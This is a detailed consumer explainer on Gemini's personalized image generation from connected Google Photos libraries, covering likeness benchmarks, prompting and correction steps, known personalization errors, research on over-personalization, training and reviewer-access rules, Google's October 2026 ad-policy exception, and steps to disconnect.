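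This is uncertain because Google doesn't update all its products at once. Google Pics, another of its image tools, got Nano Banana 2.1 only in November. The December release was also gradual, so two users might have had different models in the same week. Free users who have used up their quota may get the original Nano Banana instead, if the rule The Next Web reported in June still applies.

### How good the likeness is

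Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2 contains the most relevant measurements. People compared different models' results side by side, and the evaluators converted their choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. Two of the tests, one on edits to characters and one on requests with one to three input images, are close to what a family portrait needs. The margins of error are 7 to 12 points.

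| Model | Character editing | One to three input images |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,049 | 1,016 |
| Nano Banana 2 with extra reasoning and web search | 1,056 | 1,037 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,050 | 1,056 |
| Nano Banana (2025) | 952 | 919 |
| GPT-Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 1,025 | 1,014 |

Nano Banana 2 leads the original model by 97 points in both tests. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would prefer its picture about 64% of the time, so a free user who has run out of quota would notice the difference in some pictures but not others.

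Nano Banana 2 matches the slower Nano Banana Pro on character editing. With several input images, its standard form scores 40 points lower, which corresponds to winning about 44% of the time. Extra reasoning and web search roughly halve that gap. The faster model seems weaker at combining several pictures, which a family portrait requires.

These scores are only indirect evidence of how accurately the model reproduces faces. Google ran the tests itself, and a rater may prefer a picture for its lighting even if the nose is wrong. The second test also uses at most three images, fewer than a family of four needs if each person has a separate photo. The model card says that character consistency between the input and the result is "not always perfect", but gives no failure rate.

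Researchers outside Google have designed more direct tests. *MultiHuman-Testbench* (Borse and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,800 prompts about people doing things together with 5,550 photos of different faces. It scores each result on whether it has the right number of people, whether the faces match the reference photos, and whether the people are doing what the prompt asked. All three criteria apply to the sledging picture, which could have four excellent likenesses and still fail the first if it included a third child.

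A high face-match score can also be misleading. *WithAnyone* (Xu et al., 2025) describes a fault called copy-paste, in which a model reproduces the reference face almost exactly, including its expression and angle. Face-comparison software would rate such a picture highly, even if the father coming down the hill had the expression from his passport photo. The paper's benchmark therefore measures copying as well as likeness. DeepMind's card reports a related problem in Nano Banana 2, which occasionally pastes part of the user's photo into the new image.

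Groups are also harder than individuals because every person in the picture has to come out right. If a model gets any one person right nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four members of the family right in about 66% of pictures (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The 90% is an assumption, but at any rate below 100%, the chance of getting everyone right falls as the group grows.

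All of these tests also start with the correct reference photos. Gemini can start with the wrong ones, for instance if Google Photos has grouped the mother's photos with her sister's. The image model might then produce an excellent likeness of the sister instead of the mother.

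## Writing the prompt, checking the result and correcting it

The wording of the prompt determines how much Gemini has to guess. When a guess is wrong, the user can often trace it to a particular photo or to a mistaken assumption Gemini made about their tastes. Each needs a different correction.

### Taste prompts and likeness prompts

"Design my dream house" doesn't need anyone's face, but Gemini has to work out what the user likes. It can use the connected apps and, as 9to5Google reported, existing Gemini chats. Tom's Guide's *I just tried Gemini’s new ‘Personal Intelligence’* gives another example of a prompt that depends on taste, "Create a picture of my desert island essentials." These prompts have no single right answer, so a mistake can be hard to spot. For example, a user may not know whether Gemini included a music room because of their concert tickets or because it often draws music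 rooms.

A likeness prompt asks for an image of particular people or pets. Tom's Guide's *Google just unlocked Gemini’s smartest AI image feature for free* suggests "Turn me into a superhero with a 90s comic book art style" and "Place me in a coffee shop with cinematic, golden hour lighting." Both prompts describe the scene, so Gemini only has to find the face, and the user can see at once whether it found the right one.

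Some prompts require both faces and personal details. Sharon's "create an illustration of me and my favorite things" needs a face and a list of interests, and the claymation prompt needs several faces and an activity. These prompts are the riskiest because the picture can show the right people but be wrong about what they enjoy.

Users who already know what they want can describe it in the prompt. The mother in Ohio could ask for "a claymation image of me, Tom, Riley and Ada sledging down a snowy hill". She still doesn't have to upload anything, and Gemini doesn't have to guess who counts as family or what they like doing. A shorter prompt makes more sense if she is curious about what Gemini will choose.

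Google's advice for ordinary image prompts is useful here too. It recommends starting with a word such as "draw" or "create", naming a style, and describing the subject, what it is doing and the setting. The second Tom's Guide article recommends having good pictures of family and pets in Google Photos, clearly grouped and labelled. The article doesn't report any tests of this, but the advice fits how Gemini finds people.

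Uploading photos by hand is still better in several cases:

- The person has no label, or appears in only a few photos. A new partner or a newborn may be hard for Gemini to find.
- The picture should show someone at a certain time, such as a bride in her wedding dress or a son when he was four.
- The picture depends on a particular object or place. To see her own living room with green walls, the user should upload a photo of that room.

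Users can also upload several images and have Gemini combine them. Google's *Tips for getting the best image generation and editing* includes an example that combines a picture of an astronaut with one of an overgrown basketball court to show the astronaut dunking a ball on that court. Someone could do the same with a photo of their father and one of the house where he grew up.

A picture for somebody else also needs a detailed prompt, because Gemini's information is mostly about the account holder. If an account holder asks for her brother's dream kitchen, Gemini has little basis for designing it and might produce hers instead, so it helps to describe his tastes in the prompt.

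### Five checks, in order

When a picture looks wrong, it makes sense to start with the check that shows the cause:

1. Press "Sources" to see which photo Gemini used.
2. If it is the wrong photo or a poor one, press "+" and pick another from Google Photos.
3. If the photo is fine but the picture isn't, tell Gemini what to change.
4. If the picture contains personal details that don't belong, regenerate it without personalization.
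5. If those details keep coming back, turn Personal Intelligence off for the chat.

The Sources button is most useful for faces. If the portrait looks like the user's sister and Sources shows a photo of her, Gemini started from the wrong picture. Choosing another photo should fix this portrait, but Gemini may make the same mistake again unless the user also corrects the face group in Google Photos. If Sources shows the right person, the image model probably drew the face badly. A sharper photo or another attempt might help.

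The photo Gemini used doesn't always explain a detail in the generated image, such as a tennis racket in the corner. Engadget reports that users can ask Gemini which sources it used. Google promises only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information behind a response. The model also generates this explanation, so it may be a plausible guess. If the explanation cites an email about a tennis lesson, the user can search for that email to check.

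Written corrections can be short. Tom's Guide gives the example "Make the lighting a bit warmer", which changes the current picture without a new prompt. Settling the people and the setting before the small details is safer, because a new scene may undo earlier corrections.

Since December, users have also been able to select an object in the image editor and resize, restyle or erase it. According to Keverenge, Nano Banana 3 can separate a flat picture into layers and fill in what was hidden behind an object. Users should therefore be able to erase a stranger who has appeared at the edge of an otherwise good family portrait without having everyone else redrawn.

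Asking for several versions helps with only some faults. Gemini can make up to four images from one prompt, or up to ten for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. If the father's nose came out wrong by chance, another version may be better, but if Gemini chose a photo of his brother by mistake, all the versions may show the brother.

In April, paying subscribers could also have the slower Nano Banana Pro remake a picture by choosing "Redo with Pro" from the menu under the image. Google's tests suggest that the Pro model was better at combining several input images. Subscribers couldn't use this option once they had used up their daily Nano Banana 2 images, so it was worth trying before they ran out. It is unclear whether the option was still available after the December redesign.

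### Removing the personalization

The "Try without personalization" option is useful for prompts that draw on the user's tastes. If a user suspects that Gemini has filled her dream house with things from one hobby, she can regenerate the image without personalization and compare the two. The differences roughly show what her data added, though two images from the same prompt would differ somewhat anyway. The option is much less useful for a family portrait, because without her photos Gemini can only invent a family.

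Google described this option in March, when Personal Intelligence didn't yet work with image generation, so it may not appear under every picture. Turning Personal Intelligence off under "Tools" should have a similar effect on the next image, because Gemini then stops using past chats, saved instructions and connected apps to personalize the current chat.

Even with the setting off, Gemini can still use what came earlier in the same conversation. After three messages about golf, for example, the next picture may include golf. Starting a new chat avoids this, but the setting is on by default, so the user has to turn it off before sending the first prompt.

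Turning the setting off doesn't stop Gemini from saving the chat, and it may use that chat to personalize a later one. A temporary chat prevents both. Woodward describes it as a way to have a conversation without personalization, and Google's help page says it doesn't save activity to the account. It would suit someone designing a surprise party who doesn't want the theme to influence later images.

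### The errors Google has admitted

Venkatachary lists eight kinds of mistake that Personal Intelligence makes. His examples involve text answers, such as travel plans and shopping advice. The table applies each kind of mistake to pictures, so the examples in its middle column are hypothetical.

| Known error | How it might show in a picture | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One interest dominates | A coffee lover's dream house has an espresso bar in every room | Name other interests, or regenerate without personalization |
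| Gemini takes a relative's tastes for the user's | Golf clubs appear among "my favorite things" because the user's son plays | Tell Gemini "I don't like golf" |
| Gemini confuses family roles | "Me and my mum" shows the grandmother | Correct the relationship in Google Photos and use the person's name |
| Gemini misses a major life change | A former husband stands in the family portrait | Name everyone who should appear, and update the old label |
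| Gemini overlooks a correction | The golf clubs return a week later | Repeat the correction in the prompt and save it as an instruction |
| Gemini mixes up times | The user wears a graduation gown a year too early | Give the date, or say what hasn't happened yet |
| Gemini treats a booking as a completed trip | "My summer holiday" shows a city the user never reached | Name the trip that took place |
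| Gemini finds only part of the information | A collage of the past month leaves out most of it | List the missing events or upload photos of them |

Google calls the first error "tunnel vision". In Venkatachary's example, a user who likes coffee shops asks Gemini to plan a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. In another, a user asks what socks to buy, and Gemini suggests only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up. Gemini is right about the interest in both cases, so it would be better to correct an image by saying how much coffee belongs in it than by saying "I don't like coffee".

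The second error comes from a wrong inference about the user. Woodward says that hundreds of photos at a golf course might lead Gemini to infer that someone loves golf, when they are there because they love their son. Photo libraries are particularly likely to cause this mistake because they record where people went and whom they photographed, but seldom why. Email can cause it too, as in Venkatachary's example of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user had bought as a birthday present for a brother.

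Telling Gemini about the golf should fix the current picture. If Gemini gets a family relationship wrong, the user has to fix the cause in Google Photos. Ask Photos has a "Names & relationships" option in the three-dot menu above its text answers. According to Google, users can add a name there and, under "More options", a word for the relationship. Venkatachary says Gemini can mistake a mother for a grandmother because of ambiguous text in emails. A saved relationship gives it clearer evidence, though Google hasn't said that labels always take priority over email. The change may take days to reach Gemini, so the user should name the person in the prompt until then.

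Google also gives the example of Gemini mistaking a sibling for a friend. Gemini could then leave that sibling out of a family picture, which is easier to overlook than a wrong face, particularly in a large family. Counting the people is a sensible first check of any group portrait.

Including a former partner could be the most upsetting mistake on the list. Venkatachary says the model won't always have information about a divorce or a death in the family, and might, for example, suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user is no longer with. An image could similarly put a dead parent at this year's Christmas table, which some people might request but few would want as a surprise. "Me, Ada and Riley" is therefore a safer prompt than "my family" for anyone whose family has changed recently. The user should also check Sources, because an old group photo might lead to a former partner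 or dead relative appearing in the image even when the prompt leaves them out.

Corrections don't always last. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Venkatachary says this happens most often with ambiguous prompts. That is a problem for personalized images because Google advertises the feature with prompts that leave nearly everything open. Users can ask Gemini to remember a preference or add it to their saved instructions, which should be more reliable than relying on Gemini to find the old chat. Repeating the correction in the prompt is still worthwhile for a picture that matters.

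### An illustration: three rounds of correction

In this invented example, the mother in Ohio types Google's prompt, "create a claymation image of me and my family enjoying our favorite activity". The picture shows four clay figures on a golf course. The adults look right, but Ada, who is seven, looks about four.

In the first round, she presses "Sources" and finds that the photo of Ada is three years old, so she presses "+" and chooses one from last month. Ada looks seven in the new image, but the family is still playing golf.

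**Round 2: the activity.** She asks Gemini why they are playing golf, and it answers that many of her family photos were taken at a golf course. Those photos are from her brother's tournaments, so she writes: "We don't play golf. That's my brother's hobby. Show the four of us sledging down a snowy hill." The image model redraws everyone in the new scene, so she checks all four faces again and notices that Tom now has a beard.

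In **round 3**, she corrects a detail by writing, "Remove Tom's beard and leave everything else as it is." She could also select the beard in the image editor. The next picture is good enough to send to the grandparents.

If she changed the scene again, the beard might come back. She wouldn't have needed the second round if her first prompt had named the four people and the sledging, but that wouldn't have replaced Ada's old photo. Before closing the chat, she asks Gemini to remember that golf is her brother's hobby.

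If the image still showed Tom with a beard after the third round, she would probably save time by uploading a recent photo of each person and writing a full description. Every attempt may also count towards her image quota.

### What reviewers found

The most detailed published test is TechRadar's *Gemini can now see your Google Photos*, in which Eric Hal Schwartz tried three prompts on his own library.

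The first was "Create a cinematic scene from my life as if it were a movie." Gemini drew Schwartz looking out at the rain from an old hotel, with a notebook and compass beside him and a small plane outside. He called it "a very good AI likeness" and recognised the scene as a more dramatic version of his many travel photos.

He then asked Gemini to "turn me into a character in a fantasy adventure." The picture showed him in leather and armour on a path to a castle, carrying a glowing staff. He said the face was clearly his and that even the posture felt familiar. This was a harder test of likeness than the first prompt, because Gemini had to keep his face while replacing his clothes and surroundings.

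The third prompt asked for a picture of Schwartz enjoying his favourite hobbies "in an extreme or exaggerated way." In the image, books floated in the air, a small plane crossed the background, and planets filled the horizon. Schwartz could connect nearly everything to his interests, but Gemini had also given him wings. He didn't know why, and Gemini didn't seem able to explain them.

The likeness was accurate in all three pictures, and the one unexplained detail appeared when Gemini had to choose his hobbies. The small plane appears in the first and third pictures, which may reflect how much he travels, or Gemini may be focusing slightly too much on one theme.

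Schwartz tested one adult's face from one photo library, so each picture needed only one accurate likeness. iGeeksBlog's *Google Gemini just got Personal Intelligence* describes a request for a Pixar-style scene of the writer and the writer's family. Gemini included real people from the writer's Google Photos and based the scene on the writer's interests. The article doesn't specify whether every relative appeared or how closely each one matched.

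A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Identity Preservation Breakdown in Multi-Person Image Generation and Upscaling*, reports that Gemini preserves a single face acceptably but alters faces in group pictures. The post is about Gemini's image tools in general, so the Google Photos feature may not have the same fault.

The two Tom's Guide articles add little evidence. According to the April headline, the writer tried the feature, but the article describes Google's prompts and controls without reporting how any particular picture turned out. The June article recommends prompts and also reports no results.

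### No published error rate

Google doesn't appear to have published an error rate for personalized images. Venkatachary's paper lists eight errors without a rate for any of them, and Sharon's June announcement doesn't include an error rate for the images.

The missing figure matters because Google had already warned in its January paper that visual output was especially prone to inaccuracy. Its examples were retrieving a specific photo and generating a visual summary, and making a personalized portrait involves something like both. Google may well have done the promised further testing before the April release, but it doesn't seem to have published the results.

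The closest measurements come from academic studies of over-personalization in text assistants with memory, which can consult stored facts about the user when they answer.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) contains 1,700 test questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. Some questions were unrelated to the user's interests, and others only seemed related. The rest tested whether the assistant agreed with false claims or kept bringing up the same memory. The researchers tested six language models with four memory systems and without memory. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

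On the completely unrelated questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory and between 25.7 and 69.0 with it, depending on the memory system. The high score without memory is to be expected, because an assistant that knows nothing about a user can hardly bring up their hobbies. Among the memory systems, simple retrieval of past conversations lowered the score least, while systems that summarised the user or linked events together generally lowered it more. Google's context packing also condenses personal data, so it could have a similar weakness, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it.

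They also found a likely cause. The memory systems often returned stored facts even when none was relevant, and the models then gave those facts more than twice as much attention as the user's question, adjusted for length. If Gemini behaves similarly, a request for a dream house could bring up the marathon just because Gemini retrieved that fact.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested the decision more directly. They gave a model a request and one stored preference, and asked whether the model should ignore the preference, use it to support the answer or let it dominate the answer. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep.

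When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The four models were correct 6% to 38% of the time, even though the researchers had told them to judge whether the preference applied. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 12%. Feng and colleagues then supplied three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, which is closer to what a photo library contains. People rejected all of them in 75% of cases, the best model in 12%, and GPT-5 in none.

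The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results only partly support this, since the smallest model scored lowest in the test with one preference. They had more success with a method that makes the model consider how a user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference included. It fixed nearly 80% of the bad answers they had collected from a large commercial assistant. The same reasoning would help with pictures, because someone who wanted a golf-themed house would probably have mentioned golf.

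*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) is the study with the most recent Google model. It tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 cases in which facts from one part of a user's life might intrude on another. When the facts were in a plain list, they intruded in 56.2% of cases on average. Sorting them under headings such as "health" and "family" reduced this by about nine percentage points.

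Strict filtering, which kept only facts that closely matched the question, worked much better on that measure, cutting intrusions to 24.4%. But the models then failed to properly use helpful facts in 71.3% of the cases that called for them, up from 23.3%. Google would face the same trade-off with images, where a stricter filter might keep the golf clubs out of a user's dream house but also leave out the music room she wanted.

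These percentages can't be used as Gemini's error rate on pictures, because the studies used text and the researchers chose questions likely to cause mistakes. But Hannoon and colleagues' test supplied an average of at most about 16 memories per question, while a Google Photos library may contain many thousands of pictures.

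## What Google may do with connected photos, and how to withdraw them

Google doesn't train its AI models directly on the photos in a connected library, but it may train them on information Gemini records about those photos and on images Gemini generates from them. Since October 2026, Google has also reserved the right to use some connected data for advertising, although the example it gives involves Google Search rather than Gemini. Withdrawing photos requires changing several settings, and Google may keep some copies for up to three years.

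### What Google trains on

In January, Woodward explained the training rule using the example of his license plate, which Gemini had found in his photos. He wrote that Google doesn't use the picture directly to train the model, and that Gemini only refers to it to answer him. Google does train on his prompts and Gemini's responses, after taking steps to filter out or obscure personal data. He says the aim is for the model to learn how to find a plate number when asked, without learning his number.

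Venkatachary's technical paper from the same month has a longer list of what Google trains on, including prompts, responses, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used to help it answer. By June, Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* also listed "generated media" and information about how the models arrived at their responses. The January list may have left out generated media because Personal Intelligence couldn't make images yet. Generated media is the most important item for this feature because it includes every personalized image.

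At the top of its privacy page for Google Photos, Google promises not to train any generative AI models outside Google Photos with a user's personal data in Google Photos, and warns that other services may have different rules. Much further down, in an answer about connecting Google Photos to other services, Google says it may train on "summaries, inferences, and generated media" based on the user's library. The warning makes the two statements consistent, but someone who read only the promise would expect more protection than a connected library gets.

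The word "directly" matters because a model trained on millions of original family photos might memorise some of the faces in them. If Google trains instead on a record showing that Gemini picked an old photo of a child and the user replaced it, the model can learn to prefer recent photos, and the record doesn't have to include anyone's face.

The protection is weaker when the derived material contains nearly everything in the original. Google acknowledges that when an email is short or closely matches the request, the summary "may just be the email or file". Its help page has no similar statement about photos, but a realistic portrait could be close to the original. Nano Banana 2 also occasionally pastes part of a user's photo into the new image, so a piece of an original could reach the training data inside a generated picture. Google may filter such pictures out, but it hasn't said so.

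### Following one family photo

Suppose the mother in Ohio has a photo of Tom on the sledging hill. Only Google Photos' rules apply to it until she connects her library to another service.

Once you connect Google Photos to Gemini, Google can use your photos to infer, according to the help page, your interests, your relationships with the people in them and where you have been. It works out some of this by matching your face with the places and times of the pictures. For example, Gemini might note that your family goes sledging near Cleveland every January. Google may train on that note, although it doesn't train directly on the photos.

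When she asks for the clay portrait, Gemini uses the photo of Tom as a reference. Google still doesn't train directly on the photo, but it may train on the portrait and on her messages, including the one where she said golf is her brother's hobby.

Google may treat the newer photo of Ada differently, because the mother picked it by hand. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), dated October, when a user shares a photo through Gemini's upload feature with Keep Activity on, Google uses the photo itself to improve its services, with the help of human reviewers. This applies even if the photo comes from a connected gallery such as Google Photos. Google hasn't said whether choosing a replacement for a generated image counts as an upload. It may well count, since the user selects the file herself, so it is safer to assume that it does.

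| Item | May Google train on it? | May reviewers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's photo, which Gemini chose | Not directly | Only after feedback, or in cases of abuse or harm |
| Ada's new photo, if choosing it counts as an upload | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini's notes and guesses about the family | Yes | Yes |
| The clay portrait | Yes | Yes |
| The mother's prompts and corrections | Yes | Yes |

Google says that before training on personalized chats, it takes steps to reduce the personal information in them or applies techniques such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the result. Adding or removing that person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the mother's chats could hardly affect the finished model, but with ε = 5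 it is about 148, a much weaker guarantee. The help page doesn't give a value for ε. Since Google describes differential privacy as one option, it may not use it for personalized images at all.

Google doesn't explain what it does to remove personal information from a portrait, where the faces are the personal information. That is harder to imagine than removing it from a sentence, where software can delete a name or a plate number.

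On the same page, Google asks people not to connect apps that contain personal or confidential information they wouldn't want it to use for training. Almost any family photo library contains such information.

The rules are different for people who upload photos by hand, as users in Texas and Illinois still have to. If Keep Activity is on, Google may use the original photos. But uploading doesn't require Keep Activity, so they can turn it off, and Google then won't train on their future chats unless they send feedback. They can also use a temporary chat, which Google doesn't use for training. Users who can connect their library have the same options if they upload photos instead, but not while they rely on the connected library.

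### Who may see the chats, and for how long

Personalized images require the Keep Activity setting. While it is on, Google saves prompts, uploads and responses to the user's account and uses them to provide, develop and improve its services, including by training generative AI models. Users therefore can't make personalized images with training switched off.

The nearest alternative is to download the picture and delete the chat soon afterwards. According to the June help page, deleting activity prevents Google from using it to improve its products in the future, unless a reviewer has already seen it. Google doesn't promise to undo any training done before the deletion.

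Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, read some chats. They judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. They also check chats for safety problems and violations of Google's terms. Google doesn't say how many chats they read, so users can't estimate how likely a reviewer is to see a particular portrait.

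When a chat uses a connected library, Google says reviewers may see the user's prompts, summaries, inferences and generated pictures. They don't see the photos in the library except in cases of abuse or harm, or when the user submits feedback. A user who reports a portrait because it shows her sister instead of her may therefore let a reviewer see the original photos. If those photos are private, she would do better to correct the portrait in the chat.

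Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to service providers, so a reviewer shouldn't see whose account a chat came from. But a realistic portrait still shows what the people in it look like, and the prompt may contain their names if Google hasn't removed them.

By default, Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months. The user can change this to 3 or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. If reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years. Deleting the activity doesn't delete that copy, because it is no longer connected to the account.

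If the mother made her portrait on 10 December 2026 and didn't change the settings, Google would delete the chat from her activity in June 2028. If a reviewer had read the chat in the first week, Google could keep the reviewed copy until about December 2029, even if she deleted the chat at Christmas.

Google keeps chats for 72 hours if they are temporary or if Keep Activity is off. It uses them to respond to the user and to protect its services and the public, which may involve human reviewers. If someone sends feedback while Keep Activity is off, Google also collects their chats from the last 24 hours, including any uploads and data from connected apps. It can keep reviewed feedback and the related chats for up to three years.

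### How the advertising promise changed

Google used to scan free Gmail accounts to choose ads but stopped in 2017 after lawsuits and criticism from privacy advocates, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). Until October 2026, Google stated without exception in its privacy policy that it didn't show people "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos".

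A new version of Google's *Privacy Policy* took effect on 16 October. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) quotes the old and new sentences together. Google kept the promise but added an exception, which begins "unless you choose to make data from these services available" and covers any other Google service that supports personalized ads.

In *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), the anoni.net community, a group based in Taiwan, compared versions of the policy and found two related changes.

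| Subject | Version of 1 October | Version of 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads based on Drive, Gmail or Photos | Google doesn't show them | Google doesn't show them, unless the user makes the data available to another Google service that supports personalized ads |
| What Google may base ads on | "interests and activity" | "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services" |
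| Data that the user lets Search access | No sentence about ads | Search may process some of it to personalize content, including ads |

In the policy's example, a user asks Search about a recent hotel booking, and Search may take the details from an email and suggest things to do nearby. In the example on the Google Photos privacy page, someone turns on Personal Intelligence in Search and connects Google Photos, and Search may then use some of that data to personalize content, including ads. For instance, if the mother in Ohio connected her library to Search and asked for ideas for a winter weekend, Search might mention sledging because of her photos, and she might later see ads for snow boots.

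Google replied to the news reports in a statement that Ars Technica published on 23 October. According to anoni.net, Google said that connecting apps is entirely opt-in. It also said that ads would still relate to the user's query, the context of the response and the user's interests, but that it wouldn't base them directly on the Gmail inbox or the Photos library.

The word "directly" doesn't rule out indirect use here either. Google says on its help page for Search that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from these sources to personalize the experience. It adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads." Google may therefore select a sledge advertisement because Search has inferred from the photos that the family likes sledging, though it doesn't scan the photo library to select one.

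Advertisers don't get access to the inbox or the library, and Google says it doesn't personalize ads by sensitive categories such as health, religion, race or sexual orientation.

The change has already had some practical effect. In March, Google said that AI Mode, Search's conversational mode, would stay ad-free for now for people using Personal Intelligence. TechSpot reported that by late October Google had begun testing ads there for those users.

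### The criticism

Journalists and privacy advocates had asked about advertising before the policy changed. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* pointed out that Google saved AI answers in the user's Search Services History and used that history to target ads. An answer that drew on an email could therefore become part of the data used for targeting. Google spokesperson Allie Bodack replied that Google wasn't using Gmail data for targeted ads. Asked whether it used Personal Intelligence to target ads outside AI Mode, she said "that's not the case today."

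Lena Cohen, a staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the magazine it was "unacceptable" that a journalist had to ask. She also objected that ordinary users couldn't tell how their emails might be linked to Google's ad targeting. She was speaking about email, before the October policy change. Google has since partly addressed her objection by confirming in the policy that connected data can affect ads.

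The new wording drew other complaints. Sood (2026) argues in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that people may be happy for Google to use their information to answer a question but not to choose their ads. In *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, Shah (2026) doubts that most people would have agreed to the ad clause if Google had asked them. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no public response to the change from advocacy groups or data protection authorities.

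Google is right that the connection is opt-in, but that doesn't fully answer Shah's point. Anyone who connected Google Photos to Search between January and mid-October agreed to more personal answers while the policy still contained the promise without an exception. According to The Verge's report, which anoni.net cites, people who had already connected their apps may now see ads based on their content.

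### Whether the exception covers Gemini

Google probably doesn't currently use a photo library for advertising if the user has connected it only to Gemini. In the Gemini privacy notice, Google writes that chats "are not being used to show you ads" and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. Google last updated that part of the notice on 26 October, ten days after the new policy took effect, so the statement is unlikely to be left over from the old rules.

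The new passage in the privacy policy fits this reading. Google names both Search and Gemini Apps as services that a user may allow to access photos, but mentions ads only for Search. Shah also reports that Google doesn't use data from Gemini for ads.

Ghedin disagrees and thinks sharing anything with Gemini or AI Mode makes it available for ad personalization. He bases this on the wording of the exception, which he calls vague, and has no evidence that Google has used Gemini data this way. He is right that the exception isn't limited to Search. It covers any Google service that supports personalized ads, and Google hasn't said whether Gemini is one. If Google introduced personalized ads in Gemini, it might not have to change the exception's wording again.

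The privacy page for Google Photos doesn't settle this either. Google writes there that "some other Google services" may use connected data for ads, but doesn't list them. The assurance in the Gemini notice is about chats and doesn't separately mention what Google infers from a connected library.

Gemini can also pass information from Google Photos to another Google service to carry out a request, and that service then follows its own rules. According to the Gemini notice, when a user adds a product to their Google shopping basket from Gemini, Google saves the basket and order data to Google Wallet and may use it for ads, depending on the user's settings. If the mother asked Gemini to find a sledge like the one in her photo and put it in her basket, her photo library would have contributed to data that Google can use for advertising. Gemini has much less reason to share anything with a shop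 when it makes a clay portrait.

Google's texts therefore don't settle the question, although the evidence favours the narrower reading for now. Google could settle it with a plain statement about photo libraries connected only to Gemini.

### Whether turning Personal Intelligence off is enough

Sattelberg wrote on 9to5Google that people "can't opt out with disabling Personal Intelligence". Taken literally, this means turning the feature off doesn't opt them out. But Sood and Shah, writing for Android Authority, both give steps for opting out by disconnecting the apps.

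Sattelberg probably meant "without". His headline says that Google will target ads using this data "if Personal Intelligence is enabled", which implies that turning it off helps. Google's pages support the headline, because the exception applies only to people who make their data available to another service.

Personal Intelligence has separate settings in Gemini and in Search. The switch under "Tools" affects only a single Gemini chat, and Gemini's Connected Apps setting affects only what Gemini can use. Someone could turn off both and still leave Google Photos connected to Search, which is the connection Google names in its advertising example.

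Even the right setting doesn't affect data that Google has already saved. Google says on its Search help page that disconnecting an app doesn't delete anything from Search Services History, and that it can still use this data to improve products, including by training AI models. Shah reports that users who disconnect the apps see a warning that Google can also keep using existing data for ads. Sattelberg's sentence is therefore partly true of old data, even if he didn't intend it.

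People who like the image feature but don't want their photos to influence ads can disconnect Google Photos from Search and leave it connected to Gemini, because the two settings are separate. Shah confirms that Gemini can still use the library afterwards.

### Disconnecting Google Photos from Gemini

Someone who wants to stop using the feature altogether should disconnect the library first and then delete what Gemini has saved:

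1. In Gemini, go back to the Connected Apps setting, under "Personal Intelligence".
2. Turn off Google Photos.
3. In Gemini Apps Activity or the list of recent chats, delete every chat that contains information from the photos.
4. Ask Gemini "What do you know about me?" or open the memory summary in the settings, and delete any details that came from the photos.
5. Check the saved instructions and delete any that no longer apply.

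Google says people who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app must both disconnect the app and delete the chats. If the mother only disconnects Google Photos, Gemini can still read about the sledging in her old chat. If she deletes the chat but leaves Google Photos connected, Gemini can find the sledging photos again the next time she asks for a family picture.

Users can easily overlook the memory summary and saved instructions when deleting their data. Depending on the user's settings, the summary contains information Gemini has about the user, who can edit or delete it. Google keeps saved instructions until the user removes them. The mother asked Gemini to remember that golf is her brother's hobby, so deleting the portrait chat may not delete that fact.

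Deleting a photo from Google Photos isn't a quick substitute for these steps. Google warns that Gemini may not reflect the change for days, and the deletion doesn't remove anything from Gemini Apps Activity. Google doesn't explain the delay, but it's probably because Gemini works partly from inferences Google drew from the library earlier, which may take time to update. A former partner could still appear in a new portrait several days after the user deleted every picture of them. Disconnecting the library first should reduce that risk.

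Turning off Keep Activity also stops Gemini from using the photo library, but only until the user turns the setting back on. Google then restores Gemini's access to the apps that were connected before, even if the user turned the setting on for an unrelated reason. A user who wants to disconnect the library permanently can avoid this by turning Google Photos off in Connected Apps.

None of these steps changes Google Photos, which keeps the pictures, face groups and labels. Pictures the user has downloaded or sent to relatives also remain where they are.

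### Changing the Search and ad settings

Search has its own connection to Google Photos. Sood and Shah both describe how to remove it through the Google Account settings, and Shah adds the final step:

1. Open the Google Account and choose "Data & privacy".
2. Under "Personalization & activity", choose "Personalization settings".
3. Choose "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services".
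4. Under "Additional Personal Intelligence", open "Connected Content Apps".
5. Disconnect Google Photos, and Google Workspace too if Search shouldn't use email.
6. Open the Search Services History page and delete the saved data.

Ghedin looked for this screen and couldn't find it, possibly because everything was already off in his account. Someone who never connected Google Photos to Search has nothing to disconnect there, but the screen is still worth checking. One connection covers all the Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and Hotels, and a user might have agreed to it in AI Mode without thinking of the others.

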